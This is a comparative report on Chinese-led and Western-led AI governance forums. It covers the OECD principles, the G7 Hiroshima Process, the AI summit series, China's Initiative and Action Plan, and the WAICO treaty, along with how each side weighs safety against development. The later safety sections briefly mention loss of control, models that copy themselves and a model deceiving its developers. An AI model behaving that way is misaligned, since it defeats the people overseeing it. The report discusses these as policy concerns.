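# Chinese-led and Western-led AI governance forums compared

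## The forums being compared

International AI governance is the loose collection of agreements, organizations and regular meetings through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders, with no single body in charge. Since 2023, two groups of forums have developed in parallel. The Western-led group came out of two existing groups of rich democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7 group of large advanced economies, and a series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Chinese-led group began with a Chinese statement of principles in October 2023 and has led to a treaty for a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

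### What a forum can do, and why there are so many

Forums range from two-day summits to permanent organizations with a treaty and a headquarters, and their powers vary accordingly. The easiest thing for a forum to do is agree on a text, such as a declaration. Declarations are not binding, but lawmakers and companies may build on them later. For instance, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI drew on promises made at the early AI summits.

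Forums also gather information. The Bletchley summit, for example, led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Forums can help governments coordinate too. Britain and the United States each set up a national AI safety institute around the time of that summit, and later worked through a network of such institutes.

Fewer forums pay for projects. One American example, Pax Silica, falls outside the two groups compared here. It is a State Department initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 call for proposals under the initiative, with awards of between $1 million and $50 million. Finally, a forum can bind its members, but only through a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human-rights body with 46 member states, has drawn one up on AI,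 and the WAICO agreement is another. Nearly everything else in this field is voluntary.

AI governance forums have multiplied for several reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, so almost every international body can find a reason to discuss it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) traces how the G7, NATO, the African Union and others added AI to their existing work. New forums tend to start with a few like-minded governments, which later invite others. Official texts also often describe AI as a break with history, and Natorski argues that this language justifies new institutions by making the old ones look inadequate. Some new forums do fill a gap. Velasco and colleagues defend the summits on the ground that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems.

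In 2024 a United Nations advisory body acknowledged hundreds of AI governance guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but found no comprehensive global framework that represented the world's states. Only a few countries take an active part in the most important initiatives. China has aimed its own proposals at the countries left out.

### From the OECD principles to the AI summits

The OECD, a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019. Experts from governments, industry, trade unions and universities prepared a first document, and governments then finished the text under a South Korean chair. Natorski, citing an anonymous interview with a government representative at the OECD, reports that the chair steered the talks towards a text the United States could accept. By 2024 the principles had 47 adherents, nine from outside the OECD, including Brazil and Argentina.

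France and Canada led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which was meant to support responsible AI development through expert work. Velasco and colleagues date it to 2018, when the two countries announced the idea, and Natorski to 2020, when 14 states and the EU launched it. It grew to 29 members but never quite became stable, which Natorski attributes to French and Canadian dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate. In 2024 GPAI tied itself more closely to the OECD's AI work, and it now operates as part of it.

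The G7 first took up AI in 2016, under a Japanese presidency. Japan held the presidency again in 2023 and used it to start the Hiroshima Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. Both are voluntary, and the G7 accepted that jurisdictions might apply them differently. Under a later reporting scheme, developers describe how they carry out the code. A Friends Group launched in 2024 has brought 54 states and the EU into the process.

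The Hiroshima Process still operates, but it gets less attention from G7 leaders. The G7 updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, alongside a ministers' meeting. A month later, G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, France. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the process.

The AI summits are a separate series, with a different host each time. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, backed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. Leaders and ministers issued further declarations at Seoul in May 2024, but the more concrete result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which leading companies promised to present plans for managing the risks of their models. France added tracks on work, innovation and culture at the Paris summit in February 2025.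 More than 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where the Swiss president announced that Geneva would host the next one and the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The series had no formal structure in its early years. Velasco and colleagues, writing just before the Paris summit, called it improvised and wanted a small permanent team to carry knowledge from one host to the next. They also saw an advantage in the informality, since a yearly meeting gave companies and governments a deadline.

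### From Beijing's principles to WAICO

In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries involved in its overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative is a statement of principles and has no members in the ordinary sense. Natorski found that around 40 states, mainly developing countries, had joined workshops held under it, but China had not officially disclosed the full list. Some observers see the Initiative as a response to Western-led efforts to counter China's position in AI.

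In July 2025, China released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai has hosted annually since 2018. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster, dates the proposal to 26 July and presents it as a response to calls from the Global South, or developing countries.

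WAIC and WAICO are easy to confuse, which matters when quoting attendance figures. WAIC is a conference and trade show. Its 2026 edition, held from 17 to 20 July, drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). WAICO is an intergovernmental organization with a founding treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports 29 signatories as of 16 July.

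Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Foreign Ministry was counting 38 founding members. (Twenty-nine and eight make 37, so either the July figure left out China itself or one more country signed later.)

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (*Roundup*, from the state news agency Xinhua, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and would push to get the organization running (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, also from Xinhua, 2026). At that point WAICO had a treaty, a host city and a membership list, but it was not yet operating.

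In date order, the forums and their main texts are as follows.

| Date | Forum or text | Who started or hosted it | Main product | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WAIC | Shanghai and Chinese ministries | Annual conference and trade show | Continues; latest edition July 2026 |
| 2019 | OECD AI principles | OECD members | Voluntary principles | Active; 47 adherents in 2024 |
| 2020 | GPAI | France and Canada, with 12 other states and the EU | Expert work on responsible AI | Part of the OECD's AI work |
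| 2023 | Hiroshima Process | G7, under Japan | Guiding principles, code of conduct, reporting scheme | Active; reporting scheme updated May 2026 |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | Statement of principles | Remains a basis of Chinese policy |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Britain | Bletchley Declaration; scientific report on AI safety | Finished; series continues |
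| May 2024 | Seoul summit | South Korea, with Britain | Declarations; company safety commitments | Finished; series continues |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | France | Statement with more than 60 endorsements | Finished; series continues |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China | Thirteen-point plan | Remains a basis of Chinese policy |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | India | Leaders' and ministers' meeting; Geneva announced as next host | Finished; series continues |
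| July 2026 | WAICO | China | Founding agreement | 38 founding members; still being set up |
| June 2027 | Geneva summit | Switzerland | None yet | Planned |

### How well the labels fit

A *Western-led forum* is one started and mainly steered by the United States, its allies or the bodies they dominate. A *Chinese-led forum* is a forum or proposal started and mainly steered by the Chinese government. "Western" is a political description here, and it is slightly awkward because Japan and South Korea have done so much of the work. Neither label describes an institution's design. Natorski sorts AI forums by whether they are new and how open they are, and puts China's Initiative in the same category as GPAI and the summits.

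Bletchley was a Western-led forum even though China signed its declaration, because the British government chose the declaration's subject and ran the negotiations. France organized the Paris summit, so it was also Western-led. Classifying forums by their signatories would instead suggest that Paris was Chinese-led, since China endorsed the statement there and the United States did not.

The labels would work even worse for countries, because some join forums on both sides. Laos and Vietnam appear in Natorski's account of the Hiroshima Friends Group, and both have signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and sent a deputy prime minister to sign the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

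The 2026 New Delhi summit is harder to classify because it meets only half of the definition of Western-led. Britain and its partners started the series, but India, which is not an American ally, steered the meeting. It is sensible to call the first three summits Western-led and to refer to New Delhi and later summits simply as part of the AI summit series. It is unclear whether the next hosts, Switzerland and then the United Arab Emirates, will bring the series closer to its founders again.

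Western governments also disagree with one another. The EU endorsed the Paris statement that Washington rejected. It has a binding AI law, though it has postponed some of the main duties, while an American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. At a UN meeting on AI that July, the American delegate stressed adoption and growth, while the EU's warned against a race to the bottom. Yet the EU had joined Pax Silica only weeks earlier, as Tanner and colleagues record. "Western-led" should therefore be read as identifying a forum's sponsors, not a common policy, and it is better to name Brussels and Washington separately where they disagree.

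WAICO's membership is no more uniform. Russia and Iran have signed the agreement, and both have opposed various UN resolutions on AI, while China has sponsored one of its own.

UN bodies belong to neither side. All 193 member states could take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that opened in Geneva in July 2026, and neither Washington nor Beijing controls it. Smaller groups within the UN can still have a clear sponsor. China and Zambia lead one "group of friends" on AI, and the United States and Morocco lead another. WAICO is an independent organization under its agreement, not a UN body, although the agreement invokes the UN Charter and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

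From here on, "Chinese-led" and "Western-led" describe who started and steers a forum or proposal, not every country that takes part. The report compares the principles in the texts, the weight each side gives to safety and to development, which countries may join, who sets the agenda, and how far each arrangement legally binds its members. It also considers whether each forum is *multilateral* (run by states, with others present only as guests or advisers) or *multistakeholder* (run by states together with companies, researchers and civil society).

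## What the declarations share and where they differ

Six sets of texts contain most of the principles at issue, and three of them are Western-led. The oldest of these three is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024), which has five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations to governments. The second set is two G7 documents from October 2023, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the more detailed *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Each lists eleven actions for developers. The third is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

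The other three declarations are Chinese-led. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) contains eleven short proposals. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) deals largely with industry, infrastructure, data and training. The July 2026 meeting in Shanghai produced a fifteen-point chair's statement, which the Chinese news site Jiemian published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

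In the table below, "present" means that a text states the principle outright. "Qualified" means that it states only part of the principle, attaches a condition, or lists the subject as an issue to address. The table leaves out safety, which needs separate treatment.

| Principle | OECD | Hiroshima Process | Bletchley | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) | Chair's statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
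| People-centred AI | Present | Present | Present | Present | Qualified | Present |
| Fairness | Present | Present | Qualified | Present | Present | Qualified |
| Transparency | Present | Present | Qualified | Qualified | Present | Qualified |
| Accountability | Present | Present | Qualified | Present | Qualified | Qualified |
| Human rights | Present | Present | Present | Qualified | Qualified | Qualified |
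| Democracy | Present | Present | Absent | Qualified | Absent | Absent |
| Rule of law | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sovereignty | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Qualified |
| Non-interference | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Equal right to develop AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
| Open technology | Qualified | Absent | Absent | Present | Qualified | Qualified |

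Some of these entries are close calls. The Action Plan uses "in service of humanity" where the other Chinese texts use "people-centered". The Action Plan and the chair's statement cover only one part of what the OECD counts as accountability, the tracing of AI systems and their behaviour. None of the three Chinese texts uses the phrase "human rights". They refer instead to the "rights and interests" of humanity or of women and children, and to the rights and dignity of workers.

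A topic's absence from a text is weak evidence of disagreement, because the texts address different audiences. The G7 was writing for developers, so it had little reason to discuss a country's right to develop AI. China addressed its texts mainly to other states. The Action Plan doesn't include an equal right to develop AI either, but it contains a lot about helping developing countries develop it.

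### Where the meanings match, and where they start to drift

The two sides agree most clearly on technical matters. China's Initiative calls for developers to avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, from data collection to use. The G7 asks developers to manage their training data to reduce harmful bias. A company checking a hiring system for bias against women would do much the same work under either text.

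Both sides want developers to protect personal data. They also want to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and they support international technical standards. The OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability in 2024, and in 2025 China devoted a point of the Action Plan to energy and the environment, including joint standards for energy and water efficiency.

The declarations all call for some transparency, but they differ on who should receive the information. Under the OECD principles, people harmed by an AI system's output should get enough information to challenge it. The G7 wants developers to publish a report with every significant new release. The Initiative calls for AI that can be reviewed, monitored and traced, but does not specify who should review it, so a developer could meet that standard by opening its systems to a regulator without telling users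 anything.

The Chinese texts use "fairness" more broadly than the OECD, which applies it mainly to the treatment of people and groups within a society. China also applies it to relations between countries, the only sense that remains in the 2026 chair's statement. That statement calls for fair competition among companies from all countries but has no clause on biased algorithms. However, a separate action plan on AI ethics, released at the same conference, supports research on reducing bias, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

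The declarations differ politically on disinformation. The OECD added the subject in 2024 and paired it with respect for freedom of expression, which none of the three Chinese texts mentions. The Initiative addresses disinformation in its paragraph on sovereignty, next to manipulating public opinion and intervening in other countries' affairs. The OECD is protecting people's access to reliable information, while China is mostly protecting states from foreign influence.

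### "Human-centred" and "people-centred"

Western-led texts usually use "human-centred" or "human-centric", and Chinese ones "people-centred". The difference is partly a matter of translation. The Chinese phrase is 以人为本, literally "taking people as the root". China (2025) submitted its main AI texts to a UN science and technology commission in Chinese and English, and the English versions use "people-centered". But *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, uses "human-centered" for a new Chinese guideline.

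The OECD's list of democratic and human-centred values includes dignity, privacy, labour rights and individual autonomy, which are mostly claims that one person can make against a company or a government. In the Initiative, people-centred development is meant to benefit people collectively. It aims at the wellbeing of humanity, on condition that it ensures "social security" (the Chinese text makes clear that this means the safety of society, not welfare payments) and respects humanity's rights and interests.

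Critics of Beijing see the phrase as part of a broader political vocabulary. According to Decoding China's *People-centred*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese diplomatic language, it has been a prominent Communist Party slogan since the early 2000s. Because the Party claims to represent "the people", the slogan equates the Party's interests with the people's and tends not to distinguish individuals from the group. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of national approaches, finds that Chinese AI ethics put collective wellbeing ahead of individual autonomy.

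Suppose a city uses facial recognition cameras to track people without their consent, and crime falls. Under the OECD's list, the loss of privacy and autonomy is an objection even if most residents are pleased with the result. On the collective reading, the fall in crime could be enough to make the system people-centred.

This contrast is limited, because the Initiative also protects personal privacy and opposes discrimination. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), which compared Chinese and EU principles, argues that the Chinese principles assume citizens trust the state to protect them from companies and other third parties. It still judged the two sets complementary and universal at their core. On this account, both sides want to protect people but disagree over whether people also need protection from the state.

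In 2024 the OECD made its meaning clearer by changing the heading of its second principle, which had been "Human-centred values and fairness". As *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes, the new heading refers to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The OECD described its heading changes as clarifications. This one replaced a phrase that China could accept with several that China leaves out of its own texts or uses differently.

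### Sovereignty

The Initiative's paragraph on sovereignty contains two demands. The first is that anyone supplying AI to another country must obey that country's laws. The Chinese version, unlike the English, also requires suppliers to accept the country's legal jurisdiction. This first demand is not very controversial, and the Hiroshima code likewise says developers should comply with the laws that apply to them.

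The second demand is that nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or its "social systems and social order". No Western-led text has an equivalent. Decoding China's *Sovereignty*, by Hellström, explains that Beijing's diplomacy usually treats sovereignty as absolute and a country's human rights record as beyond international scrutiny. Beijing has applied the same idea to the internet, where "cyber sovereignty" means state control over the information that reaches users.

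The Chinese view that Hellström describes conflicts with the Hiroshima documents, in which the G7 insists that states must meet their obligations under international human rights law. If a government uses AI to monitor a minority, the G7 position allows other governments to object, while under the Chinese view their objection would be interference.

However, the Initiative's clause is narrower than the doctrine. It covers the use of AI to interfere but not criticism of how another government uses AI. It is still broad enough that a government could invoke it against a foreign chatbot whose answers about local politics it dislikes, by claiming that they disturb the social order.

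Western-led texts also allow for national differences, without mentioning sovereignty. The Bletchley Declaration refers twice to "national circumstances", and the G7 allows different methods of applying the Hiroshima principles but not departures from the principles themselves. The Initiative calls for full respect for differences in policies and practices, and the 2026 chair's statement extends this to "social systems", which would cover the form of government.

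Some countries like the word "sovereignty" for their own reasons. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) report in *Pragmatic pluralism* that the African Union asserts sovereignty over data to prevent "digital colonialism". A government worried about foreign companies taking its citizens' data may welcome a sovereignty clause without sharing Beijing's view of human rights.

### Monopolies, blocs and democratic values

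In the Initiative, China opposes drawing "ideological lines" and forming "exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI. It also opposes disrupting the global AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the obvious targets are the export controls on advanced chips that the United States introduced in October 2022 and the alliances supporting them. "Monopoly" here means that a country, or its companies, controls something others need and can cut off the supply, which has little to do with competition law.

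The Chinese version of these clauses is a little milder than the English. It condemns only *malicious* obstruction and *malicious* disruption, while the English omits "malicious" in both places. A government that restricts exports for what it considers good security reasons could therefore argue that the Chinese version does not apply to it.

China's later texts are milder still. The Action Plan calls for fewer technology barriers, and the 2026 chair's statement calls for stable supply chains and expresses concern about the fragmentation of AI governance. Neither condemns exclusive groups. The complaint appears mainly as a demand for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries.

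China has also added conditions to its support for open technology. In 2023 it called for making AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms, without stating any exceptions. The 2025 Action Plan limited the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The 2026 chair's statement also included respect for companies' own choices and for intellectual property.

On the Western-led side, the OECD encourages investment in open-source tools, while under the Hiroshima code developers should keep model weights secure. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. The code is aimed at theft and unauthorized release, so it does not prevent developers from choosing to publish their weights. The gap on openness is smaller than it appears from the 2023 texts alone.

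Respect for democratic values is the clearest principle on the Western-led side. The OECD expects everyone involved in AI to respect them throughout a system's life. The G7 goes further and tells organizations not to develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine them. Its code of conduct lists threats to democratic values, such as disinformation and harm to privacy, among the risks developers should consider when testing.

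These clauses also describe who belongs to the group. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) includes the rule of law and democratic values among "our shared principles". GPAI's founders used similar language. A government outside the group can easily read this as drawing the kind of ideological line China opposes in the Initiative.

China's Initiative lists democracy and freedom among humanity's "common values", along with peace, development, equity and justice. But Decoding China warns that Beijing often uses such terms in its own sense. The Initiative does not connect democracy with elections or independent courts, and it gives every country an equal right to AI whatever its social system, so a one-party state can comfortably endorse it. The Hiroshima documents mention democracy together with the rule of law, human rights and due process, which makes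 the term much more demanding.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the overall gap in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They gave fifteen instruments and institutions a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several principles, based on how much they emphasize it. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety, so totals can range from −2 to +3. China's Initiative scored +1.5, the OECD principles and Bletchley −1, and the Hiroshima Process −1.5.

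The ordering is plausible, but the formula subtracts rights from sovereignty, which assumes the opposition between them that the results seem to show. A text that strongly supports both therefore scores the same as one that mentions neither. The formula also hides differences within each side. The OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration get identical scores, although only the OECD's text mentions democracy or the rule of law. The researchers acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently and that they have not yet tested this.

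### What shared wording is worth

Before most of these declarations existed, researchers had noticed that texts on AI could use the same words to mean different things. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines for AI from governments, companies, professional bodies and others, and sorted their contents into eleven broad principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and solidarity appeared in only six.

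The agreement looked weaker on a closer reading because the documents differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. On transparency, for example, some recommended that companies disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing information about data use or a system's limitations. Some recommendations were also in tension. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

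The wide disagreement that Jobin and colleagues found is a good reason to distrust lists of shared principles, but it is not evidence about China, because none of the 84 documents came from a Chinese issuer. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that the search covered only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. American and British organizations produced 34 of the documents. The disagreement was therefore mostly among rich countries, many of them allies. Some of the differences between Chinese and Western-led texts may likewise have no geopolitical cause.

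Governments can also cooperate without agreeing on their reasons, which is a good reply to the sceptics. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a practical step and leave the deeper justification open. For example, a Chinese official and a European official could agree on tests for algorithmic bias even if the first wanted them for social stability and the second for individual rights. The paper applies the idea to disputes between AI policy researchers, not rival governments, though it mentions a similar proposal for cooperation across cultures.

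Turobov and colleagues offer some evidence for this more hopeful view. They examined 327 documents from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 group of major economies. All four prioritised the same ten themes but used different tools to address them. On bias, APEC favoured controlled trials of new rules, while the African Union committed to more representative data. The researchers conclude that different rules can achieve similar results, but policy documents are much better evidence of similar aims than of similar results.

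Shared wording can also be too general to be much use. China and the United States both belong to APEC, whose members issued the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (APEC, 2026) after a forum in Chengdu in July. It encourages them to share experience and foster responsible development while bearing in mind their "diverse needs", which is compatible with almost any AI policy.

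The Bletchley Declaration is a better test because both sides accepted wording that differs from their own. The G7 had published the Hiroshima documents, which include clauses on democracy and the rule of law, two days before the summit opened. The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither, yet every G7 country backed it. China also backed it, although it refers to human rights several times.

The practical results depended on whether the governments tied the wording to a specific task. They tied their shared concern about the most capable models to supporting international scientific research, and the report on the safety of advanced AI followed. They attached no comparable task to human rights, so each government could decide for itself what that phrase meant in practice.

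## Safety and development, and whether the two sides traded places

Safety is harder to compare than fairness or transparency because governments use the word for several problems. Sometimes they mean the safety of everyday products, such as a chatbot that might encourage a teenager to self-harm or a diagnostic tool that might miss tumours in some groups of patients. Regulators can deal with these faults much as they would with a dangerous car or drug. At other times they mean national security threats, such as terrorists using AI to help design a weapon or a hostile state using it to break into a power grid.

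The Bletchley summit was mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale. This overlaps with national security, since a terrorist's weapon could cause a catastrophe. But even without a terrorist or hostile state, a catastrophe could come from *loss of control*, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it.

"Development" is also ambiguous. It can mean building more capable AI, using AI to grow an economy, or helping poorer countries obtain and use the technology. American officials usually mean capability and growth, while Chinese diplomats speaking to the Global South emphasize access more.

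### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). Translators into English have to choose between the two, and their choices vary. The China AI Safety and Development Association has *anquan* in its Chinese name and "safety" in its English one. But when Chinese leaders spoke at WAIC in 2025 about balancing the same two goals, Dawn's headline was *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. Some translations use both words, including Xi's *Full text* (2026), the official English version of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC in July 2026.

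Chinese officials usually pair *anquan* with development, and the 2023 Initiative asks countries to emphasize both equally. In 2026 Xi used the image of a fine horse that gallops with both speed and stability. The pairing makes it hard to tell which goal ranks higher, because an official can quote whichever half suits the audience.

*Anquan* also covers things that few Western researchers would call AI safety. It includes checking whether a model's answers might harm China's national image, as well as whether the model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Some Chinese institutes test for both, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Chinese policymakers also use a related term, "controllability", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Rebecca Arcesati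 of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes this in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the 2026 conference.

### The argument for a swap

Between 2023 and 2026, the two sides appeared to trade places. In 2023 Britain held a summit on the dangers of advanced AI, while China insisted that every country had a right to develop the technology. By 2025 the American vice president was mocking worries about safety, and in 2026 Xi warned publicly about losing control of AI.

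The two sides traded places only if Western-led forums moved away from safety, Chinese-led forums moved towards it, and each ended up roughly where the other began. Both could have changed a good deal without meeting that last condition.

### How Western-led forums changed the subject

The names of the summits roughly show a shift in emphasis from safety to development. Britain held the AI Safety Summit. South Korea followed with the AI Seoul Summit, whose declaration put innovation and inclusion alongside safety. France then held the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit, which concentrated on development.

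The agendas changed along with the names. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a Paris summit that focused heavily on economic opportunity and ended with announcements of very large investments. US Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety", and his government refused to sign the summit statement.

Kraus found a similar change in the G7. In the 2023 Hiroshima code, its members asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that might copy themselves. Their Statement on AI for Prosperity, from the Alberta summit of June 2025, does not contain the word "safety". The main risks it raises are strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology. NATO also changed its emphasis. Its 2024 AI strategy had a section on misuse, but a year later the alliance planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of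 identifying a need, and to accept some risk in doing so.

The G20 continued in this direction under an American presidency in September 2026 with *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Because the G20 includes China, the compact is only partial evidence about Western-led forums.

Kraus gives several reasons for the change. The most obvious is the Trump administration, which sees foreign regulation as a threat to American companies and wants to beat China. But France began moving away from safety before Trump returned to office. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, about 18 months after proposing that the Act cover them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, was warning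 that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. A different American president might therefore not reverse the move away from safety.

### Renaming the institutes

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that work to reduce the risks of AI. The British and American ones test advanced models, including for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary promised that the institute's work "won't change".

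That was not quite right, since the same press release ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus points out that Britain had pledged in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation. But the institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It did not drop loss of control either. Ten days after the change, a minister told parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

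The American change went further. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) promoted as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes its new focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list omits loss of control, and a focus on "demonstrable" risks is a poor fit for a danger that researchers want to prevent before anyone can demonstrate it. CAISI's job also includes guarding American technology against foreign regulation that Washington considers unnecessary.

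Observers disagreed about how much the new name mattered. Carvao (2025) argued that it marked a change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under the new name.

Kraus's account of American politics suggests that both could be partly right. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, because the phrase has sometimes covered misinformation and diversity. An institute that wanted to keep testing models for bioweapons risks therefore had a good reason to call the work something else, so the absence of the word "safety" is weak evidence by itself. The list of risks and the new job of resisting foreign regulation are better evidence, and they support Carvao's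 view.

In December 2025 the institutes' international network also dropped "Safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which the members issued in San Francisco, describes them as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety.

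The new title describes a method but not its purpose, since a laboratory can test a model either to find dangers or to reassure customers. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the title, presented public trust as vital to the adoption of AI. The technical work has continued, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul where members worked on common practices for evaluating models.

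### What remained of the safety agenda

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the best evidence that the Bletchley agenda survived internationally. Britain still backs the report, which continues to cover the possibility that people will lose control of AI systems. In July 2026, participants in the policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize saw different forums converging on a similar set of risks, including biosecurity and harm to individual autonomy. They partly credited this report and a newer one from a UN scientific panel. But governments can read such reports without acting on them.

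Some everyday safety issues have also returned to the G7. Tanner and colleagues record that at Évian in June 2026, its leaders called for chatbots that adapt their language to children and for joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. Kraus lists other work that continued through 2025, including joint testing by several institutes, but he considers such examples increasingly the exception.

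The United States turned its attention back to the dangers of advanced models in 2026, mostly through domestic policy. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the change to April, when the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about the model's cyber abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

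Under the order, officials create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government and developers choose those partners together, so that early access can help organisations such as critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences.

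The order is a serious response to one kind of danger. Its classified tests deal only with cyber capabilities, so it would cover a model that deceived its developers only if the model was also good at hacking. The word "safety" does not appear in the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's view of AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector".

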